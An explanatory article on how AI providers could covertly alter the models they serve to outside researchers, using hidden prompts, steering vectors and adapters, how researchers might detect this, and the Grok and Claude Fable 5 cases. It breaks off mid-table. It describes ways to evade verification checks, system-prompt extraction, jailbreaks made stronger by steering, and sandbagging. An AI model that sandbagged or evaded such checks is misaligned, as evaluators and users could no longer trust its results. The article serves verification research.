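# Covert modification of AI models given to outside researchers, and how model access can be verified

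## What outside researchers are given and what they must take on trust

Most leading AI models are closed. The company that trains the model keeps it on its own servers, and everyone else sends it text over the internet and reads the reply. Outside researchers mostly have the same access. An academic who measures a model's political bias, a nonprofit that checks whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and a firm that ranks models by coding skill all depend on the company under study to run the model. They cannot see which model produced a reply, or what the company did to the text before and after the model processed it. If the company altered the model for their account or their topic, their findings would not describe the model other people use.

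A language model consists of its weights, the billions of numbers, set by training, that turn an input into an output. A snapshot is one fixed version of those weights, saved at a point in training or release. The served configuration is everything else that shapes an answer, such as hidden instructions, filters and numerical precision. The developer trains the model and the provider runs it, though for closed frontier models one company often does both. An outside researcher is anyone who studies the model without working for its developer. A covert modification is a change to the weights or the served configuration that the researcher does not know about and that could alter the findings.

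### The path of a request

Suppose a university researcher wants to know how a model answers a chemistry question. Her script sends a message to the provider's API (application programming interface, the channel through which programs use the model). The message contains the question, the model's name, a few settings and a key that identifies her account. The provider can therefore tell who is asking, and about what, before the model runs.

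The provider's software reads the model name in a researcher's request and picks a server. A name can refer to one snapshot or to whatever version the developer currently recommends. The software can also send the request to a different model from the one named, which is called model substitution. A rule for substitution can depend on server load, the researcher's account or the topic of the request.

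The question may then pass through a filter, often a small AI model trained to recognise dangerous requests, which can block or divert it. Next, the server places the question inside other text, chiefly the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user often cannot read. At this stage the provider can add a sentence to the question or rewrite it.

The server splits the assembled text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and runs them through the weights. It can alter this computation without changing the weights file. It can round the numbers to fewer digits to save memory, or attach an adapter, which is a small set of extra trained weights. It can also add a steering vector to the model's activations (the intermediate numbers in the computation) to push its behaviour in a particular direction.

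What comes out is a score, or logit, for every possible next token. The server turns the scores $z_i$ into probabilities with the formula

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

and draws one token at random according to those probabilities. $T$ is the temperature, one of the settings that the researcher may be able to choose. If only two tokens are in play, with scores of 2 and 1, the likelier one comes up 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero the top-scoring token always wins. So a provider that quietly ignored her temperature setting would change her results without touching the model.

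The server generates the answer one token at a time. Many models first write out long reasoning, and the provider decides how long it can be and whether the researcher can read it. A second filter may check the answer before the server sends it. The reply is usually labeled with the model's name, but the provider's software writes that label, so it doesn't prove which model ran.

A researcher who receives a refusal cannot tell whether it came from a filter, the system prompt or the weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) counts this among the main limits of text-only study, because researchers cannot see what parts a system has and so cannot examine the filters separately from the model. Repeating the question helps little, since random sampling makes an unaltered model's answers vary too.

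### Kinds of access

Some researchers get more than text. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, sorted the possibilities into sampling from a model, fine-tuning it (training it further), inspecting its internals, modifying them, and receiving background such as training data or earlier snapshots. The kinds that matter most for checking a model's identity are these:

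| What the researcher gets | What it allows | What still rests on the provider's word |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Reading answers to chosen prompts | Everything behind the answer |
| Log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities above) | Measuring the model's preferences directly, where text alone would take many repeated samples | That the numbers come unaltered from the named model |
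| Fine-tuning | Training the model on the researcher's own examples, for instance to bring out dormant abilities | Which snapshot the training started from, and how the provider carried it out |
| Activations | Reading, and sometimes changing, the internal numbers during a run | That this run uses the same weights as everyone else's |
| Weights | Running the model on the researcher's own machines | That the provider serves these weights to customers, and with what settings |

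Black-box access usually means access to inputs and outputs alone, white-box access means access to the full internals, and grey-box access covers what lies between. Authors draw the boundaries differently. Casper and colleagues list fine-tuning under white-box access, whereas *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box access and reserves white-box access for researchers who can also define the training objective. It is therefore safer to ask exactly what a researcher could do than to rely on the label.

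Casper and colleagues also describe what they call de facto white-box access, in which a researcher can run any process on the model through an interface but cannot copy the weights. This protects the developer's property and serves most research purposes. It does little to establish which model the researcher is studying, because the researcher sees only the activations that the provider's server sends. A researcher who holds a copy of the weights, by contrast, knows that they have not changed from one day to the next, but still does not know whether they are the weights of the model the public is using.

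How much researchers depend on the provider has long varied with their employer. Bucknall and Trager reviewed 66 AI safety papers in 2023. Of the 37 from industry labs, 26 studied models the researchers could access internally. Only one of the 18 academic papers used internal access; ten used openly available models, five used an API and two used a mix of sources. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 report, found that third-party access was still often limited to black-box use of an API and depended on the developer's discretion.

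Researchers who don't know enough about the model they are studying can draw wrong conclusions even if nobody has tampered with it. In Bucknall and Trager's twelve interviews, eight researchers complained of missing information about models, including which model an API was serving. Their report describes an author who attributed a model's behaviour to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method guided by people's ratings. After publication, several credible sources told the author that the developer had not used this method on that model, so the explanation no longer held.

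### Who the researchers are, and which model each needs

Benchmark operators publish scores to help people compare models, so they need the same released product that customers get. Any special treatment spoils the comparison, even if it makes the model better.

Some outside evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities. They include nonprofits like METR, which measures how far models can act on their own, and SecureBio, which tests their knowledge of biology. Charnock and colleagues point out that the safeguards on a released model can hide what it is able to do, so these evaluators may ask for the filters to be turned off and for a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that teaches a model to refuse. An evaluator testing the safeguards themselves needs them on, and both kinds of evaluator need to know which safeguards are active on the model they were given.

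Academics need access to a fixed version of a model, because nobody can replicate an experiment on a model that has since changed. Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers keep old versions available and say clearly which model a researcher is using. Government institutes also test models around the time of release. UK AISI has described independent evaluations as a snapshot of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities, and considered the science too new for them to certify a system as safe. Even this limited use requires knowing which system was tested.

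Auditors examine a company's claims and procedures as well as its models, and their access has recently grown. In November 2026 OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that staff from METR, Transluce, Goodfire and Apollo Research would work inside the company. They may receive snapshots, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) had argued for such an arrangement, saying that some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. To assess those risks, evaluators should study the internal model, which the public may never use.

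Critics think the access is narrower than OpenAI promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees at all and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the organisations.

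Researchers who work on site must also take some things on trust. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a pilot review in July and August 2026. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two worked on devices that OpenAI issued. OpenAI later told them that it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Charnock and colleagues note that in an earlier evaluation, METR relied on OpenAI's assurance that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

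Researchers can seldom insist on more. NPR reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test the GPT-6 Astra model before release, but got four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard among evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Four days leave little time to check a model's identity as well as study it. During a longer evaluation, however, the developer may keep changing the model, and the version tested may differ too much from the one released.

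### Four questions

The question "Is this the real model?" is too vague to test, so it helps to split it into four questions that can be answered separately.

1. Are the weights the same as those of the snapshot that the provider named?
2. Are the settings the same, meaning the whole served configuration?
3. Is this the model that is deployed?
4. Does every user get it?

When a benchmark operator tests a released model, the provider could run exactly the released weights but let the model reason for five times as long as it does for paying customers. Even a perfect check of the weights would miss this advantage, because it comes entirely from the settings.

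Deployment is a separate question because a provider can serve researchers the snapshot it named and then release a different one. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) distinguishes research, internal deployment to employees and external deployment to the public, with a different mix of safeguards at each stage. A researcher's model can match the one customers use and still lag behind the one staff use. A single researcher cannot answer the last question from one account, however many requests she sends, because it concerns what other people receive.

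Some outside researchers want a model that differs from the public one and receive it by agreement, as when an evaluator is given a helpful-only model. Problems arise when researchers are wrong about whether their model matches the public one.

### What counts as covert modification

The change in the helpful-only model is disclosed, so the evaluator can report it and allow for it in the results. Disclosure can also be partial. A developer might state publicly that it weakens some answers on certain topics but not indicate when it does so. A researcher then knows that her data may be affected but not which part, so the change to any given answer is still covert. This is one form of conditional modification, which applies only to some requests, accounts or topics. The invisible limits on AI research in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 are an example.

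Ordinary updates differ from covert modifications because the developer announces the new snapshot when it points the general model name to it. A researcher who used the general name may get a break in her data, but she could have known about the change. If a provider promised that a name would always refer to the same snapshot, then swapped the weights without saying so, that would be a covert modification even if the new weights were better in every respect.

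Faults are unintended changes, such as a server misconfiguration or a bug in the sampling code. They can distort findings as badly as deliberate changes, and the provider may not know about them. If a provider discovers a fault and neither fixes nor discloses it, the fault becomes a covert modification.

Through an API, different causes of a change in a model's answers can look alike. A test may show that two sets of answers probably came from different systems, but researchers must learn the reason from another source, such as documents or the provider's own admission. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) describe a verification problem in remote evaluations, where it is hard to confirm that the model under test is the one first provided. One risk they name is that someone substitutes a simpler or "sanitized" model.

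### Why a developer might do it

The possible motives would lead to different kinds of modification, so a check designed around only one motive will miss modifications made for the others. How often any of these motives leads to action is a separate, empirical question.

A developer may want a model to look safer or less capable than it is, because a finding of dangerous capability can delay a release, trigger costly safeguards under the company's own policies or attract regulators. Casper and colleagues observe that a developer who knows the tests can change the model's outputs on those tests without fixing the underlying flaws. A model is said to be sandbagging when it performs below its true ability on a test, whether the developer arranges this or the model does it unprompted.

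High scores on public rankings bring customers and investors, so a provider might give a benchmark operator a stronger model, a larger reasoning budget or a system prompt tuned to the test.

A provider might also covertly modify a model to hold back rivals. Some people who study a model also build competing ones, and the provider could give them worse help with AI research. A user who is openly refused knows to rephrase the question or go elsewhere, but may not notice a weaker answer. This makes covert modification useful against criminals as well. An honest researcher working on the same topic would get the weaker answer too.

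Some changes would protect a provider's secrets. Charnock and colleagues note that log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and architecture. A provider therefore has reason to make them less precise or withhold them. It might also replace a model's reasoning with a summary to keep competitors from training on the reasoning.

A provider might also alter a model to save money, since large models are expensive to run. It could round the weights to fewer digits, cut the reasoning short or send easy questions to a smaller model. A provider with this motive would have no need to single out researchers. If it treated them like its other customers, comparing accounts would not reveal the changes, even though neither group was getting the model it had asked for.

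## Three ways to alter a served model: prompts, steering vectors and adapters

A provider with one of these motives does not have to train a second model. In June 2026, Anthropic listed three lighter methods in the system card for Claude Fable 5 (the technical report that accompanies the model): prompt modification, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which produces adapters (quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, 2026). All three have ordinary uses. None requires changing the weights file, so a provider could use any of them and still truthfully say it was running the named snapshot.

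### Prompt modification

Changing a prompt takes no training and very little preparation. Someone writes a sentence, and the provider's software inserts it into the prompt. The software can also have another model rewrite the user's question, for instance to make it narrower.

A short text can noticeably shift a model's answers. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, wrote pairs of system prompts, one neutral and one biased, to study how outsiders could detect ideological steering. One neutral prompt told the model that it was a helpful assistant, and the biased version added that it was a Christian who believed in the truth of the Bible. Other biased prompts told the model that it believed in a conspiracy theory and should let the belief influence its answers without mentioning it. The model's answers to general political questions changed measurably, even though the questions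 did not mention the theory.

Adding a prompt requires extra computation to process its tokens, but a server can process a fixed system prompt once and reuse the result, so even a long one need not add much. A provider can also tailor the text to individual requests, because its software assembles the prompt afresh each time. However, the model may not obey the prompt. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) notes that models still do not reliably rank the operator's instructions above the user's, so a user's wording can weaken or reveal a hidden instruction.

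Hidden text can show up in token counts, which many APIs report because they bill by the token. A researcher with the model's tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and its official template (the standard markers around each message) can work out how many tokens her message should take and check whether the API reports more. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *AgentProv* for 75 endpoints (points of access to particular models) on OpenRouter, which resells access to models from many providers.

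They found that 44% of the endpoints departed from the official template, but a departure is not necessarily a hidden instruction. Some endpoints reported fewer tokens than expected, and others gave counts that changed from call to call. Nine reported the same number of extra tokens on every call. Five of these had only one extra token, which could be just a space. The largest surplus was 25 tokens, enough for a sentence or two of instructions, on an endpoint for the small model Llama-3.2-3B. Another endpoint's surplus varied between calls, which would happen if the provider added text to only some of them.

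This check requires a public tokenizer and template, so Wang and colleagues could work out the expected token count for only 84 of the 358 endpoints OpenRouter listed. It also relies on the provider to report the actual count accurately. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) warns that a provider could overstate token counts to inflate its bills. A provider could also leave its own additions out of the count. If the software replaces a question with another of the same length, the check will find no extra tokens.

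The model may also reveal the hidden text. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* cites a 2025 study of 14,904 custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions. The study found that those instructions could be extracted from 92.2% of them. Amateurs wrote many of those prompts, so the figure may overstate how easily a large developer's prompts leak. But *Just Ask* (2026) recovered system prompts from leading models using only standard API access, and concluded that nobody can currently keep a prompt secret. A leak from a single conversation is weak evidence, because models can invent a plausible system prompt. The evidence is stronger if the same wording comes back across many separate attempts.

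Longer prompts take longer to process as well, but a sentence adds so little time that ordinary swings in server load would hide it.

### The change to Grok's prompt in May 2025

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began answering unrelated questions with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. The next day, xAI said in a statement quoted by Gizmodo that someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said this violated its internal policies and core values, in a part of the statement carried by IT-Online.

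xAI did have a review process for prompt changes, but whoever made this one got around it, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported. The company promised further checks on employees' changes, a team to watch for incidents around the clock, and publication of Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It was not the first such episode. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, when, according to Engadget, Grok briefly censored some sources.

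The case is useful because the provider confirmed the cause. One edit to the prompt changed the behaviour of a public product the same day, with no new training. People noticed because Grok brought up South Africa when users had asked about something else. If the instruction had affected only answers to questions about South Africa, users would have had much less reason to suspect anything.

xAI never released the altered prompt, as Kröger and Barkett point out, so outsiders can neither reproduce the effect nor check the company's account. Publishing the current prompts helps researchers see what a provider says it is using. They then need some way to test whether the published prompt is the one in use.

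### Testing whether a given system prompt is in use

In *Has My System Prompt Been Used?* (2025), Levin, Cherepanova and colleagues proposed such a test to help people find out whether someone had copied their system prompt without permission. Kröger and Barkett adapted the method to watch a chatbot for changes.

The tester chooses a set of questions and collects several answers to each from two sources. One source is the service under test. The other is the same model running with a known prompt or, for monitoring, the same service at an earlier date. An embedding model, which turns texts of similar meaning into similar lists of numbers, converts every answer into such a list. The tester averages the lists from each source to get $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, then measures how closely the averages point in the same direction:

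$$s = \frac{\mu_1 \cdot \mu_2}{\lVert \mu_1 \rVert \, \lVert \mu_2 \rVert}$$

This number, the cosine similarity, is 1 if the directions are identical. It will usually be slightly below 1 even when nothing has changed, because the model samples its words at random. To measure how much chance alone lowers it, the tester pools the answers to each question, randomly splits them into two new groups and calculates the similarity $s$ again. The tester repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits in which the similarity was no higher than the original. If it is below 0.05, the tester concludes that the two prompts differ.

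Kröger and Barkett tried this on several commercial models. With the religious prompts, they made 100 comparisons per model, 77 with a biased prompt and 23 with an unchanged one. The test caught 73 of the 77 biased prompts on GPT-4o and 76 on Claude Sonnet 4, with one false alarm for each model. With the conspiracy prompts, it caught all 62 on GPT-4o and 61 of 62 on Claude, with one false alarm in 38 unchanged comparisons for each. They also wrote a version of the long system prompt that xAI had published for Grok 4, biased towards a conservative Christian worldview. The test caught this in all 37 trials and raised no false alarms in 13 trials with the unchanged prompt. Since the Grok trials all used the same alteration, they provide little evidence about smaller edits to a long prompt.

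A tester who attributes a positive result to the prompt has to assume that the weights and other settings stayed the same. The test also reacts to trivial edits. According to Kröger and Barkett, Levin and colleagues found that spelling mistakes in a system prompt can be enough to cause a positive result. More general tests of a model's output have the same weakness. When Wang and colleagues used a single space as the system prompt, one such test wrongly reported a different model for three of the five models they tried.

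A researcher who ran the test every week on an unchanged service, with a threshold of 0.05, would get two or three false alarms a year. The harder problem with closed models is finding a baseline. Outsiders usually cannot run the model without whatever text the provider adds, so they can compare the service's outputs only with earlier ones and would miss hidden text that was there from the start.

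### Steering vectors

A steering vector acts after the text has become numbers. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and after every layer the token has an activation $h$, which is a list of numbers. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, give a typical length of about 2,000 numbers for a model with two billion weights. Steering adds a second list of the same length:

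$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The vector $v$ sets the direction of the push and $\alpha$ sets its strength. A negative $\alpha$ pushes the model the opposite way.

The most common way to find $v$ is to compare activations from two sets of examples. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, used multiple-choice questions in which one answer showed a trait, such as sycophancy, and the other showed its opposite. They ran the model on each question twice, once with each answer, and recorded the activation at the answer letter. With $N$ questions $p_i$, answers $a_i^+$ that show the trait and answers $a_i^-$ that do not, the vector is the mean difference:

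$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[h(p_i, a_i^+) - h(p_i, a_i^-)\right]$$

The two versions of each question differ only in the answer, so most of what they have in common cancels out. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and averaged (3, 1) with the trait and (1, 2) without it. Then $v$ would be (2, −1). Steering at a strength of 0.5 would move an activation of (5, 5) to (6, 4.5).

Developers can also train a vector directly on examples of the behaviour they want, which tends to work better. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) reports that one such method takes about 666 trillion operations per concept, or seconds on a modern data-centre chip. Choosing the strength $\alpha$ can take more work. If it is too small, the behaviour barely changes, and if it is too large, the answers lose quality or ignore the question. Bao and colleagues say the usual search for a good value requires hundreds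 of sample answers for each vector. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) reports that small changes in strength can make a model's output break down completely.

The server adds the vector at the chosen layers and otherwise runs the model as usual. It can do this for some requests and not others. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) describes a plug-in for vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, that lets the operator set the vector, layers and strength for each request.

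Applying a steering vector takes a few thousand additions, which is trivial beside the billions of multiplications needed for each token, but the measured slowdown depends on the software. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* reports about 15 milliseconds per token with ordinary steering, compared with 10 without it. *Dr. No* (2026) steers a model towards abstaining when it is asked questions about images, which raised the time for ten questions by 1%, from 839 to 847 milliseconds. Bao and colleagues designed a vector that acts only on a few tokens of the prompt, so the server writes the answer at normal speed. Reply speed is therefore weak evidence for or against steering.

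Steering often changes more than its target. Li and colleagues measured how often six openly available models, with between 3 and 32 billion weights, complied with harmful requests. Qwen 14B complied with 4% of the requests when unsteered and 42% when steered towards "self-awareness", a trait with no obvious link to safety. Adding a simple jailbreak (wording meant to get past a model's refusals) raised the figure to 80%. Across all the models and traits, the largest changes were a rise of 57 percentage points and a fall of 50. The direction was hard to predict from the name of the trait. Steering towards sycophancy generally made models more compliant, as one might expect, but steering towards coordinating with other AIs made them refuse more.

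Li and colleagues traced the effect to overlap between the steering vectors and each model's refusal direction, which they calculated from the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Vectors that pointed partly against this direction weakened refusals, and vectors that pointed partly along it strengthened them. For one type of jailbreak, the overlap explained at least 85% of the variation in five of the six models, but almost none in the smallest. Removing the overlapping part from the vectors reduced the effect of steering on refusals, which supports this explanation.

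A provider that steered a model for a reason unrelated to safety could change its safety unintentionally, and a researcher measuring refusals would mistake the side effect for a property of the model itself. General benchmarks might not reveal this change. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) studied a related technique, in which the developer applies the steering vector during training. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, hardly changed, but steering against hallucination cut the success rate of harmful requests by 39 to 85 percentage points on all three models.

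The side effects could in principle reveal steering, but a provider may be able to reduce them. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) found that steering made every kind of jailbreak it tested more successful. A correction trained in the same study removed much of this damage while keeping scores on general benchmarks mostly within a few points of those under ordinary steering.

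A provider can choose exactly which requests to steer, but has less control over how steering changes the responses. Li and colleagues studied broad traits, so their results do not settle whether a vector could weaken a model in one technical subject and leave its other abilities alone. Steering is harder for researchers to spot than a hidden prompt, because it adds no tokens and gives the model no text to leak. Comparing the weights file with a published fingerprint would not reveal it either. Researchers who can read the model's activations have a better chance of detecting it.

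### Adapters

Most of a model's weights sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. At each step the server multiplies an input $x$, which is itself a list of numbers, by a matrix $W$. The best-known kind of adapter, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves $W$ alone and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, $B$ has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and $A$ has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Each holds 32,768 numbers, so the adapter adds 65,536, about 0.4% as many as $W$ contains. A higher rank allows more varied changes but takes more space. For a model with 128 matrices of this size, a rank-8 adapter would have about 8.4 million numbers and take up about 17 megabytes at two bytes per number.

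The server does not need to build the new matrix $W'$. It can calculate the two parts separately:

$$W'x = Wx + B(Ax)$$

The product $Ax$ is a list of eight numbers, so the second part takes little computing. The second part also depends on the input, whereas a steering vector adds the same list every time. Training can therefore produce an adapter that changes some answers a lot and others very little.

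Training an adapter takes more effort than writing a prompt but much less than training a model. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained adapters for two models, with 3 and 7 billion weights. They used only 500 examples for each, with five passes through the examples, on a single A100 chip. An adapter for a much larger model would need more computing, and a subtle change in behaviour would probably need more examples.

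Separating the two parts of the calculation also lets one server switch adapters between requests. The server keeps one copy of the large matrices in memory, does the shared calculation and adds each request's own small term. Companies use this to serve customers who have each fine-tuned the same model. *LoRA Land* (2024) ran 25 fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B on a single A100, with software that fetched an adapter from storage when a request for it arrived and handled requests for different adapters together. *S-LoRA* (2023) served 2,000 adapters at once. Throughput fell slightly as the number of adapters grew, and in most experiments levelled off at around 100 adapters.

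A large service spreads its adapters over many machines. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) describes a system in which a coordinating program looks up where the requested adapter is stored, uses a second table to choose a server, and sends the request there. Normally the customer's request specifies the adapter. The same lookup would work if the provider's software chose the adapter without telling the customer, so a company that already offers fine-tuned models has most of what it would need to do this.

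An adapter adds no extra tokens and no instruction that the model could repeat. The main weights file stays the same unless the provider merges the adapter into it. Merging removes the adapter's small extra calculation, but the weights then differ from the original snapshot, and everyone served from that copy gets the change.

An adapter may still be detectable from the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues compared their fine-tuned models with the originals on everyday questions, and their statistical test detected the difference before training had completed one pass through the 500 examples. The test detected adapters trained on harmless instructions as well as harmful ones. But Zhu and colleagues had genuine copies of the models for comparison, and they did not train their adapters to leave everyday answers unchanged. A researcher would have neither advantage with a closed model and an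 adapter trained to change answers on only one subject.

### Altering only some requests

A provider can apply any of these changes to every request or only to requests that match a rule. The rule is a small program that runs before the model and checks whatever the provider knows about the request, such as the account, the text and earlier messages. If the request matches, the server adds the hidden prompt, steering vector or adapter.

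Zhu and colleagues give a formula that covers all such rules. Let $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the genuine model gives answer $y$ to request $x$, and $\pi_1(y \mid x)$ the probability for the altered one. The service as a whole then behaves like this:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = (1 - q(x))\,\pi_0(y \mid x) + q(x)\,\pi_1(y \mid x)$$

The function $q(x)$ is the chance that the provider alters request $x$. If $q(x)$ is always 1, everyone gets the altered model. If it is always 0.1, about one request in ten gets it, at random. It can also be 1 for questions about a certain subject and 0 for all others, so a researcher who asks only about other subjects gets the genuine model. Zhu and colleagues also let $q$ depend on past interactions, so a provider could treat a request differently after a suspicious series of earlier ones.

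Every API request carries a key that identifies the account, so a provider needs only a list of accounts to alter the model for one company or research group and leave its other customers unaffected. Researchers could check for this by asking colleagues at another institution to run the same questions. The colleagues would get different results, provided that their accounts are not also on the list.

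A rule based on subject matter needs a classifier, a model that reads each request and estimates how likely it is to concern the subject. Many services already run classifiers to block dangerous requests, so using one for this purpose would add little expense or delay. Comparing accounts does not reveal the alteration, because everyone who asks about the subject gets the altered answer. Averaging across subjects also shrinks the effect. If a benchmark has 500 questions, five of them on the subject, and the alteration lowers the score on those five by 30 points, the overall score drops by 0.3 points, which looks like noise.

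When a classifier looks for a rare subject, even a low error rate can make most of its flags wrong. If 1,000 of a million requests concern the subject, a classifier that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others would flag 950 correctly and 999 by mistake. More than half of the altered answers would go to people the provider had no reason to target. Outside researchers who study dangerous uses of AI are more likely than most users to be wrongly flagged, because their requests resemble dangerous ones. When a service openly blocks a request, the user can complain and the provider can correct the classifier. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* observes that hidden changes remove this feedback, so the errors may persist or spread without anyone outside noticing.

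A provider can also apply a modification to every request but design it to affect only certain questions. A system prompt that is always present may contain an instruction that applies only to those questions, and an adapter can be trained to be similarly selective. If software instead inserts text only into flagged requests, the token count may jump when the researcher switches subject. A constant prompt adds the same number of tokens to every request, so only the answers change.

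*Notes on Inference Integrity*, from the research organisation Forethought, argues that such changes are far easier to hide than changes to what a developer trains a model to do. A company can introduce or withdraw them quickly and limit them to a small group or even one person. A researcher who returned a week later to repeat a strange result might find the model behaving normally. Forethought also worries that once companies can do this well, governments may press them to do it for other ends, though it offers no case in which this has happened. The technical part of the argument is better supported, since tools for changing prompts, vectors and adapters request by request already exist for ordinary uses.

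The three channels compare as follows:

| Channel | Cost | Precision | Visible traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt modification | A few minutes of writing, then some extra tokens to process on each request | Can apply to a single request, but the model may not follow the instruction | Surplus tokens if the provider counts them honestly; hidden text that the model may repeat; a shift in the answers |
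| Steering vector | Paired examples and a search for the right strength; measured slowdowns range from about 1% to 50% | Can apply to a single request, but often changes other behaviour, such as refusals | No added text or tokens; sometimes slower replies; side effects, and poor or garbled answers if the push is too strong |
| Adapter | A training run, with 500 examples enough for small models; little extra memory or computing afterwards | Can apply to a single request, and training can confine the change more closely to chosen behaviour | No added text or tokens; a shift in the answers, which may appear only on certain subjects |

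## The invisible limits on AI research in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), it has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only a small group of vetted partners could use, plus extra safeguards against misuse. One of these safeguards made the model worse at helping people build advanced language models, and Anthropic designed it to be invisible to users. Anthropic adopted these limits as company policy, whereas xAI had blamed the change to Grok on someone acting without permission. Anthropic dropped the secrecy within about two days.

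### What Anthropic published and what it hid

Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, promised to discuss "each of Fable 5's new safeguards in turn". As *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out, the post covered only three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train another). If a classifier detected one of these, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer instead, and Anthropic would tell the user.

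Anthropic described a fourth subject, frontier LLM development (work on the most advanced large language models), only in section 1.5 of the 319-page system card. Anthropic's examples were pretraining pipelines (the software for a model's first and largest stage of training), systems for training a model across many machines, and the design of AI chips. Fable 5 would still answer such requests, but Anthropic would make the answers less useful by modifying the prompt, adding a steering vector or attaching an adapter. Anthropic introduced these methods with the words "such as", so it may have had others, and it did not say when it would use each one.

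*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* quotes the original section in full. Anthropic wrote that the safeguards "will not be visible to the user" and that it expected them to have little effect on anything except frontier LLM development. It said it added them because it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky models with weaker safeguards, and because its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models.

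Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those organisations could still be large. If they accounted for all the affected traffic and each sent an average number of requests, at least 30% of their requests would get weaker answers. AI companies probably send more requests than average, which would lower that share.

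People learned of the limits from section 1.5 of the public card, where Anthropic disclosed that it weakened some answers. Nobody could tell whether it had weakened theirs. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, credited Jonathon Ready with drawing attention to the passage.

Some press accounts described a different mechanism. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* says researchers found that Fable 5 quietly rerouted requests to a lesser model. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) likewise wrote in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that the program would default to a less capable model. Anthropic had ruled this out in the original text: "Fable 5 will not fall back to a different model."

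The distinction affects which checks could have worked. A test for model substitution would have found no other model. Some users could get weaker answers than others even if the weights and the deployed model were both genuine.

### The reversal

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that criticism began within hours of the release. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to leading models for his work in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies used safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, who leads the nonprofit research group Fast.ai, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried. His objection would apply equally if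 the restriction were open.

On 10 June, the day after the release, Anthropic said it would make the safeguards visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's statement to WIRED: "We made the wrong tradeoff and we apologize for not getting the ..." Anthropic promised that Opus 4.8 would visibly take over flagged requests "starting this week". Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

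The company also gave a reason for the limits that was not in the original section 1.5. A spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the United States and its allies had an advantage in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and that the safeguards would stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to erode that advantage, for instance by optimising their own chips.

Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June. The two versions of section 1.5 differ as follows:

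| | 9 June | 11 June |
|---|---|---|
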